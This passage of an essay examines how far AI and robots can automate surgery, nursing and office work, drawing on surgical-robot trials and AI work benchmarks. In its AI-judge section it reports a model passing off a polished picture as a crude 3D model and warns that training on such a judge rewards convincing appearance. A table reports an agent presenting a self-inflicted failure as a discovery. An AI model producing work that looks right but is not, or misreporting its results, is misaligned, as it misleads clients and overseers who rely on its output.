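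Schaal adds that skills that evolution has had time to perfect should vary little between people, and treats wide variation in ability as a sign that machines can learn a task. Surgery is an awkward case because it is manual work, yet surgeons vary widely in skill. In a 2013 study by John Birkmeyer and colleagues, surgeons rated videos of 20 of their peers performing stomach-bypass operations. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. Schaal's reasoning suggests that machines might learn to perform surgery before they learn some nursing tasks, such as making a bed with a patient in it.

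One objection to the evolutionary explanation is that vision is also ancient, yet machines now recognize faces better than most people. Another is that researchers rarely study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the paradox may partly reflect which tasks they find interesting. A rival explanation is that machines lack data on physical skills, because the internet is full of text and pictures but has almost no record of the forces in a person's hand as it works. If that is the main cause, the paradox should fade as companies record more movement. Even the evolutionary explanation implies only that physical skills need more computation or better methods, not that machines can never have them.

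### Robots that surgeons operate

Most robotic surgery involves no automation. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon sits at a console and the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of American operations and control every movement.

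Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 0, no autonomy, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 2 the robot does one task that the surgeon specifies, and at Level 3 it carries out a plan that the surgeon has approved. Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. But *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places a hair-transplant robot from 2005 and a knee-replacement robot from 2012 at Level 3. A robot can follow a plan more easily on bone, which stays where the scan showed it, than on a bowel, which moves when an instrument touches it.

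In 2022 a robot called STAR stitched a live pig's intestine. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, as Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* explains. STAR's developer, Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, then turned to machine learning.

### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Krieger's group trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The robot had to put three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and cut the duct, then do the same to the artery. The team divided this work into 17 tasks.

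Two neural networks control the robot. The first takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in English, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns the instruction and images into movements of the robot's arms. In a video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project website, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the first network redirects it to one.

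*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours. Two research assistants recorded the demonstrations at the robot's console. Neither was a clinician, but a surgical resident had trained them. They used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors short of closing, so they could repeat each task many times on the same organ. They also deliberately put the instruments in wrong positions and recorded how to recover.

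Recovery matters because small errors add up over a long operation. If the robot slips in a share $e$ of tasks and corrects a share $r$ of its slips, it completes $n$ tasks with probability

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 5% chance of a slip on each task and no corrections, it would finish all 17 tasks 42% of the time. If it corrected nine in ten slips, it would finish all 17 tasks 92% of the time.

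The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight new gallbladders without human help. It also worked when the team changed its starting position or used red dye to imitate blood. Eight successes don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three gallbladder operations in 1,000. Researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to be fairly confident that a robot was no worse.

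The experiment also left out much of what makes the operation dangerous. A surgeon's worst mistake is to cut the main bile duct, mistaking it for the gallbladder's own duct. The main safeguard is careful dissection to expose the anatomy, which people had already done before the robot began. They had also excluded about 10% of the organs for unusual anatomy, and a third robot arm held each organ still. A living patient breathes and bleeds, and the surgeon has to respond to complications.

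### Live animals and the first patients

Later in 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that a robot trained in simulation had done assistants' tasks, such as holding tissue aside and picking up gauze, in a live animal. That December, the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot used a robot to clamp and cut a live pig's bile duct. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) says in its headline that the robot had no human assistance. But tech360.tv's *Chinese Robot Autonomously Performs Pig Surgery with AI Model* reports that surgeons supervised throughout and that the robot got 88% of the steps right on the first attempt.

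Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 by removing the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. A robot trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits, using an electric current to cut. It completed three operations, each in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the arm before it started, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

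A surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to signal when the robot should start the next phase of the operation. The robot could perform the movements, but its estimate of the current phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

Robots have also begun to take over parts of eye operations on people. In October 2025, ten patients in El Salvador had cataract surgery with a robot called Polaris. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that the surgeon Uday Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the operations and only supervised it during parts of the other five. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports no adverse events. The robot was still experimental, and Ophthalmology Management's *Horizon Completes World's First Robotics-Assisted Cataract Surgery* notes that the FDA had not approved it.

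In July 2026 surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs using humanoid robots they controlled remotely. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the operations took much longer than with specialized systems. The experiment tested the hardware and provides little evidence about whether robots could operate autonomously.

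Devgan is "100% certain" that during his career he will see a robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons. He reassures colleagues that a surgeon will still have to supervise each operation, perhaps from thousands of miles away, but one supervisor might be able to watch several operations at once. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) raises a training problem like the one in translation: robots may first take over the routine steps that prepare trainees to step in when a robot fails.

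### A nurse's shift

Nursing is even harder to automate as a whole, because a nurse switches between very different tasks all day.

| Part of the shift | What machines do | What nurses still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Hoists and powered beds take the weight | Position the patient, fit the sling, prevent a fall |
| Medication | Cabinets dispense drugs, scanners check them, robots deliver them | Give the drug and notice when something is wrong |
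| Observation | Sensors measure vital signs, software predicts who will get worse | Notice a change in colour, mood or behaviour, and act |
| Records | Software drafts notes from speech | Check and sign the notes |
| Reassurance | Chatbots answer questions, robot pets occupy some patients | Almost all of it |

Ann Hendrich and colleagues timed nurses in 36 American hospitals for a 2008 study. The nurses spent 35% of their nursing time on paperwork and 17% on giving medication. Paperwork is the largest part of the job and the easiest for a language model to take over. In late 2025 Microsoft extended its Dragon Copilot software, which drafts notes from conversations, to nurses.

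Several generations of robots have failed to take over the work of lifting patients. Robear, a Japanese robot, could lift a person out of bed in 2015 but never went on sale. In 2025 engineers at Waseda University showed a 150-kilogram humanoid, AIREC, rolling a man onto his side, as a carer does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. They hoped to have it in care homes around 2030 at a price of about $67,000. If it worked eight hours a day for five years, it would cost about $4.60 an hour before maintenance, far less than a carer's wage. The harder problem is building a machine that can lift frail people without ever injuring them.

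Machines have made **medication** safer without replacing nurses. Eric Poon and colleagues found in 2010 that barcode scanning at the bedside cut non-timing errors from 11.5% to 6.8% of doses. Wheeled robots also carry drugs and samples around hospitals, which saves nurses walking but leaves the bedside work to them. The American robot Moxi had made more than a million deliveries by early 2026. Foxconn began testing a similar robot, Nurabot, at a hospital in Taiwan in 2025, and says it could cut nurses' workload by up to 30%.

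**Observation** of patients provides the best example of a machine using nurses' tacit knowledge. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues built a warning system, CONCERN, that detects this pattern in the records. In a trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays, published in 2025, patients had a 36% lower risk of death on wards that used it. But the system depends on nurses who make the rounds and get worried, so a hospital that replaced them with sensors would lose the signal.

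Reassurance is harder to measure. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the same toy with the robotics switched off was that residents engaged with it more.

Robots can also create work. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try out a lifting machine. The staff soon stopped using it because they had to wheel it from room to room and it left them less time with residents. Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than those without. This doesn't prove that robots create jobs, since growing homes may buy more robots, but there was no sign of mass replacement.

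In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of registered nurses would grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of home health and personal care aides by 17%, compared with 3% for all occupations. An ageing population drives most of the projected growth. The forecasts are weak evidence about how robots will affect these jobs, since the bureau's forecasts for translators were too optimistic.

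### Is robotics following the bitter lesson?

The shift from STAR, which depended on engineers' plans and markers, to later robots that learned from demonstrations fits Sutton's account. More data also helps. In *EndoVLA-OOV*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to find targets outside an endoscope's view. Increasing the training set from 312 recorded attempts to 1,050 raised its success rate from 40% to 90%, with the same model and test. However, this compares only two training-set sizes, and the task involved steering a camera, not cutting.

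The evidence from the rabbit experiment is more mixed. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation. The robot strained dangerously against the incision in 88% of runs with an older vision network, but in 6% with one trained on general images. A network trained on surgical images brought no benefit. Sutton would expect both results. But a large model trained for medical robots in general never completed the approach to the appendix, and the successful design relied on human knowledge of the operation's phases. Engineers also added five checks that had to pass before the current could flow.

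The main obstacle to scaling is a shortage of data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and robots have no comparable record of physical work. He recommends using conventional engineering to build robots useful enough to sell, so they can collect data on the job. Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton in 2019, objects that video leaves out touch. A film of a surgeon's hands does not record the signals from the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in each hand.

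Surgery may be able to get around the shortage of training data, because robots operated by surgeons record their movements as a by-product, while nurses' manual work isn't recorded this way. If the average da Vinci procedure takes an hour at the console, da Vinci robots produce about 3 million hours of recordings a year, whereas the gallbladder robot was trained on 20 hours. Surgeons may therefore be supplying training data much as translators did with translation memory, provided that patients, hospitals and the manufacturer allow its use.

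Simulation can replace some real data. Legged robots learn to walk by falling millions of times in simulation, but soft tissue stretches, tears and bleeds in ways that are hard to simulate. In the rabbit experiment, practice on dead tissue made little difference once the robot had enough data from live animals. Simulators are already useful for testing, though. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes using digital replicas to see how a robot handles unfamiliar situations before it enters a real operating room.

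Hardware also slows progress. A da Vinci surgical robot can cost more than $2 million, so few laboratories can run a hundred of them day and night. General-purpose robots are much cheaper, and *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) found that a robot using accessible, non-specialized hardware could learn to hold the thread while a surgeon sews from a modest number of demonstrations.

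Safety is the limit that more money does least to remove. AlphaZero learned by trial and error, but a surgical robot can't learn that way on patients because its mistakes would injure them. Recorded operations are a poor substitute for trial and error. As Yee and colleagues let more of the vision network adapt to surgery, it predicted the surgeon's recorded movements better, but the share of dangerous runs in simulation rose from 6% to 69%. Developers need to test a surgical robot in a good simulator, then on animals, then on patients who consent.

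### Do patients want a person?

Patients tend to prefer human care, but the preference varies with the circumstances. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. Of those told a doctor would do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told a computer would, though both were described as equally accurate. The reluctance came largely from a belief that a machine would overlook what was unique about them, and it disappeared when the machine only advised a doctor. In a 2023 survey by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, Americans split almost evenly when they imagined choosing between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis.

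Who does the work matters more when the work is comforting someone. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their emotional experiences and gave them AI-written replies. People found the same kind of reply more empathic if they thought a person had written it, and some chose to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. Better technology may not change this, because part of what people value is that another person took the time.

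Embarrassment can reverse the preference for a human. Gale Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed no human was controlling it. Some patients may likewise prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet. Familiarity also matters. Millions of people have paid for laser eye surgery, in which a computer-guided laser reshapes the cornea while the surgeon supervises.

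In most of these studies, people spent a few minutes making choices that cost them nothing. None followed patients who had lived with both kinds of care for months, and a preference for human nurses might weaken if those nurses cost more or took an hour to come. Hospital patients seldom get to choose, because the hospital decides how many nurses work at night. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, and such rules protect nurses' jobs regardless of what patients would choose.

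## Tests of AI on work from many occupations

Most of the results so far come from tests designed for a single profession, which makes it hard to compare professions. Several organizations now test AI on computer work from many occupations. In February 2026 the best scores on three of these tests were 4%, 30% and 74%, so a score means little unless we know what the AI had to do and who judged it.

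### How the tests work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American economic output. Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company prepares a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at an investigations firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic, came very close to human performance, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

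The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI bought most of the work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the freelancer delivered, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators compare the two versions. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

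Mercor built APEX-Agents around the jobs of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its simulated offices contain duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about other clients. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, and the same folders hold privacy laws from elsewhere. The comparison below draws on Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

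| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI receives | A request and only the files it needs | A request and an office full of files, many of them irrelevant | A brief and only the files it needs |
| What it delivers | Mostly documents and spreadsheets | Usually a written answer | Videos, 3D models, audio, designs |
| Who judges | Experts, against a professional's work | A language model, with a rubric | Trained evaluators, against a professional's work |
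| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Scores have risen since then. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mercor has also reported that the leading model scored 75.5% on long tasks in banking, law and consulting.

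Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on tasks from a wide range of jobs. Its organizers accept new tasks through a public website so that the test keeps up with the agents. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% of the tasks in June 2026. The pass rate on the hardest tier was 2.6%.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each of six models had one attempt at each task without help. It got about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65%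 of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested a month later, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the employee standard.

### Why the scores differ

Task length is a poor explanation for the gap between scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents. Professionals need less than a third as long for an APEX-Agents task as for a GDPval task, yet in February the best score on APEX-Agents was less than half the best score on GDPval.

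The amount of context the testers supply matters more. In GDPval, the testers have already picked out the relevant files, which is part of the job in most offices. Mercor's Brendan Foody argues in Data Phoenix's *A new benchmark backed by Mercor shows AI agents struggle* that real work means moving between chat messages, shared drives and other tools, because no single person supplies all the context. A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which the agent's responsibilities change. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20% (EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026)). The gaps between models are so large that an average model's results are a poor guide to what the best one can do.

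GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index don't let the AI ask the client questions or respond to feedback. This makes the tests harder than real work, where a freelancer can send the client a sketch and ask if it's what they had in mind. But it also makes them easier, because the brief has to be complete enough to need no questions.

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index have a lot to do with file types and software. An agent can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing code, since these are mostly text and numbers, but a ring design or an animated advertisement requires graphics programs that people operate by looking at the screen and using a mouse. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops that some agents used, so those agents had to use less capable programs. In the first round of tests, agents also had only an hour per project.

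By July 2026 the testers had greatly improved these conditions. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from the better setup. But better models account for much of it, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% under broadly the same setup, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget ($150 per project instead of $50). Agents have since become better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the company's previous model.

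Scores also depend heavily on how strictly testers grade. A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements scores 65% if the testers average over requirements and zero if they demand all of them. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The same caution applies to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, in which Claude Fable 5 passed 56.4% of the grading criteria on a typical attempt at 160 accounting tasks. Mercor considers it more important that models rarely succeeded consistently.

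Finally, some testers choose tasks because AI fails at them. Mercor used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Epoch dropped a task that AI had learned to do. A low score on such a test shows that difficult work remains, but not how much of the job it makes up. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because many tasks don't justify the price of the best model. Their test instead has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. That is a sensible way to measure how useful the newest models are, but the extended claim is about every profession, so testing it also requires tasks from less lucrative ones.

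### Do errors compound over a long project?

Small errors add up over a long project, as they would for the gallbladder robot. If an AI gets each of $n$ independent steps right with probability $p$, the chance that it gets them all right is $p^n$. At 95% per step, that is 60% for ten steps, 36% for 20 and 13% for 40. People often cite this arithmetic as a reason to expect that AI will remain unable to complete long projects. METR's time horizons are also based on the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

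When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professional had worked on them, AI success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The formula predicts that they would fall steeply. An AI that succeeds on 15.8% of ten-step projects would have to get each step right about 83% of the time, so it would succeed on 40% of five-step projects and 2.5% of 20-step projects.

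One explanation is that the hours a person needs for a task are a bad measure of how many chances an AI has to fail at it. The earbuds project took its freelancer 60 hours, and Brand and Burnham suspect that such projects take so long because of their many fiddly details. Some digital art and code that would take a person hours can take an agent minutes. A skilled person can sometimes transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but models couldn't do either in July 2026.

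Errors are also not independent. Suppose a share $q$ of projects contain only steps the AI can do, which it gets right with probability $p$, and the rest contain at least one step it can't do at all. The chance $P$ that it succeeds on a project is then

$$P = q\,p^n$$

With $q = 0.17$ and $p = 0.995$, the AI succeeds on 16% of ten-step projects and 14% of 40-step projects. A difference that small would be undetectable in the data, since 15.8% of 240 projects is only 38 successes.

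If this explanation is right, the length of its projects does little to protect a profession from automation. Essential steps that AI can't do protect it more. Progress could then come in jumps, because a model that learns one new skill may suddenly be able to complete every project for which it lacked only that skill. Compounding still matters when a project contains many separate facts that all have to be right, such as the citations in a legal brief.

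### An AI judge that overrated newer models

Having people judge 3D models and videos is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four older AI models roughly matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

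| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it greatly exaggerated how good the new ones were. The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging such work requires the same skills as doing it. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to notice the deception, and AI is still weak at using 3D software.

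The judge's threshold came from older models, whose failures were probably easier to see. As models improve, more of their bad work looks good, and a judge that relies on appearance becomes less accurate. If a developer used such a judge to score attempts in training, the model would learn to produce convincing pictures instead of sound designs.

A more detailed rubric wouldn't necessarily help. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for individual projects and found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They instead had three people judge the work as a whole, and reported agreement above 94%. But when only 2.5% of the work succeeds, two judges who each accepted 2.5% of it at random would agree 95% of the time. High agreement is therefore little evidence of how reliable the judges are on close cases, which are becoming more common.

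### What AI still gets wrong

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* classifies the failures of the early agents. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the failed projects, incomplete work 35.7% and faulty files 17.6%. In 14.8% the work was inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The best models of 2026 fail in less obvious ways:

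| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone | Fable 5's version was far better than earlier ones, but the prongs were crude |
| Make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company | The animation became smoother and better timed to the voiceover, but Fable 5's version still fell short of finished work |
| Run a pilot experiment on AI models | GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a discovery about the models |
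| Design a graphic in Epoch's style | Fable 5.1 had many examples to learn from but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one |

The failed experiment would worry an employer most. A client can see that a chart is cluttered, but a reader would have to know the experiment's setup to see that the discovery was false.

AI has recently learned to do other tasks. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. On the Remote Labor Index, even the early agents had some success with sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, reports and data retrieval. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a study in which American adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For images from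 models released since 2025, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, though an image that passes for a photograph may still not be what the client needs.

Progress can be fast once a task has a clear goal. Mantell and Stewart report that models could hardly finish the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, but half a year later their successors won more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. In Epoch's work tests, models also did better on clear tasks than on open-ended ones. They did best at coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide which experiment was worth running.

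Employees can learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*, and the testers found little evidence that the models learned from experience. Tests that allow only one attempt at each task can't detect this weakness, which Sutton considers the main defect of language models.

In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho became the first person at Epoch AI to test AI agents on tasks from his own job (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). The agents failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

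### Uneven reliability

Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

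Joshua Gans's model, which Buchanan used to argue for human oversight, makes it possible to calculate how far an average can mislead users. It treats requests as points on a line. The AI knows the answers at some points and makes larger errors in wider gaps between them. Suppose there are three gaps, with lengths of 1, 1 and 10. The average gap is 4, but a request at a random point has a 10 in 12 chance of falling in the longest one. The average width of the gap that users encounter is

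$$\frac{1^2+1^2+10^2}{1+1+10} = 8.5$$

In Gans's model, the known points lie at random along a line, with an average of $\lambda$ per unit of length. The average gap between them is $1/\lambda$, but the gap around a random request averages $2/\lambda$. Doubling the density of known points halves both averages, so the gap around a random request is still twice the average gap.

A user who knows where an AI's gaps are can avoid them, and so may gain from an AI that is too unreliable to use blindly. Professionals therefore have reason to learn a model's weaknesses, but these change with each new model, and Mollick's experience suggests that they are getting harder to find. The assumption that gaps fall at random is questionable, because laboratories buy training data for the work that customers will pay for. Gaps in contract review should therefore close sooner than gaps in a rare speciality.

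### AI against expert forecasters

All of these tests judge work soon after the AI delivers it. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately left out work such as search-engine optimization, which takes time to show results. Forecasting tests fill part of this gap, because a forecaster also has to make a judgement long before anyone can check it. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ that someone gave an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

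$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% gets a score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. It extended the trend to estimate that models would catch up around November 2026, plausibly between December 2025 and January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so the result shows only that the best people were still ahead in 2025. That summer, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus tournament with more than 500 entrants.

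VCBench, a 2025 test, covers venture capital, which Andreessen thought might be among the last professions to be automated. It contains 9,000 anonymized profiles of company founders, and the AI has to predict which of them succeeded. Most of the nine language models tested beat the record of leading venture capital firms, after adjustment for how rare success is. The comparison is rough, because the firms chose from real companies at the time and also had to persuade the founders to take their money. Still, it suggests that AI can already do the part of the job Andreessen was willing to concede.

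Slow feedback seems to be a smaller obstacle where somebody has recorded many old cases and their outcomes. A developer can hide the outcomes and train a model on decades of experience in a few days. The main danger is that the model already has access to the outcomes. Brand and Burnham found this problem in about 5% of GDPval tasks, including one that calls for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. Old cases also help less when the world has changed since then.

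### Demand for freelancers

Freelance marketplaces show whether clients still pay people for work that AI can do in tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services as AI use grew. Clients were combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in reporting that AI changes freelance work rather than destroys it, because OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers.

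SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes an independent working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients may believe AI has narrowed the gap between good and average freelancers. They may also trust profiles less now that anyone can have AI write a polished one.

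Small freelance jobs have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) ("I dug through the freelance platforms' data and found that ordinary people are struggling to earn money on the side") reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork listings, counted 32% fewer writing projects, 27% fewer in IT and networking, and 20% fewer in translation. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. The fall in the whole market may have other causes, but it can't explain why entry-level projects fell so much more.

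According to Upwork's own figures, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65), though many more freelancers may be sharing it. The joint study found that such projects have larger budgets than other work, which can remain true even as their average price falls.

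Clients seem to be dropping some kinds of freelance work faster than the Remote Labor Index's automation rate would suggest. One reason is that the index contains a lot of design and video and relatively little writing, and AI is better at writing. Clients can also use AI that can't complete a project alone. Somebody who used to pay $100 for product descriptions can write them with ChatGPT, correct them and accept a result slightly worse than a professional's. The freelancer loses that job even though the index would count the result as a failure.

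## What the professions have in common and where they differ

Six obstacles to automation recur across the professions. The work is harder for machines when results are slow or expensive to check, when data and local context are missing, and when the work requires physical action. Legal responsibility, growing demand and a preference for dealing with a person can keep people employed even when a machine does the work well. The scores below are rough judgements of how much of a profession's work each obstacle protects in late 2026, where 0 means hardly any, 1 means part and 2 means most.

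| | Verification | Data and context | Physical action | Legal responsibility | Growing demand | Preference for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (diagnosis) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess players | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematicians | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
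| Programmers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Surgeons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurses | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up a row would be misleading. Chess players, translators and programmers would each total 3, but chess players are the safest of the three because audiences want to watch people, and that protects nearly all of their paid work.

### Which obstacles computation wears down

More computation speeds up verification only if the check is a computation. An independent program checked the Riemann proof in under 28 minutes, but the researchers in the Swedish screening trial had to wait for cancers to appear between appointments. Medicine and law benefit instead from a record of how past cases turned out. Collecting one takes money and time but seldom requires new legislation.

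Better models can work with less data, as when Google added languages to its translator without paired translations. But no model can reliably supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as something a client forgot to tell a lawyer. Other facts are recorded but confidential, and developers can use those records only if the law or the client allows it.

Surgery shows what computation can and can't contribute to physical work. It can improve machine vision and allow practice in simulation, but it doesn't provide cheap, safe hardware or a way to learn from mistakes on living patients. Neither law nor custom makes these obstacles permanent, but removing them will take engineering and years of trials.

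Legal responsibility is different because legislatures, regulators, courts and insurers decide who has to sign off on the work. Better AI performance can only give them a reason to change the rules. England's regulator let Garfield use AI to pursue debts, while American public insurance still pays for a scan only if a doctor makes the final reading.

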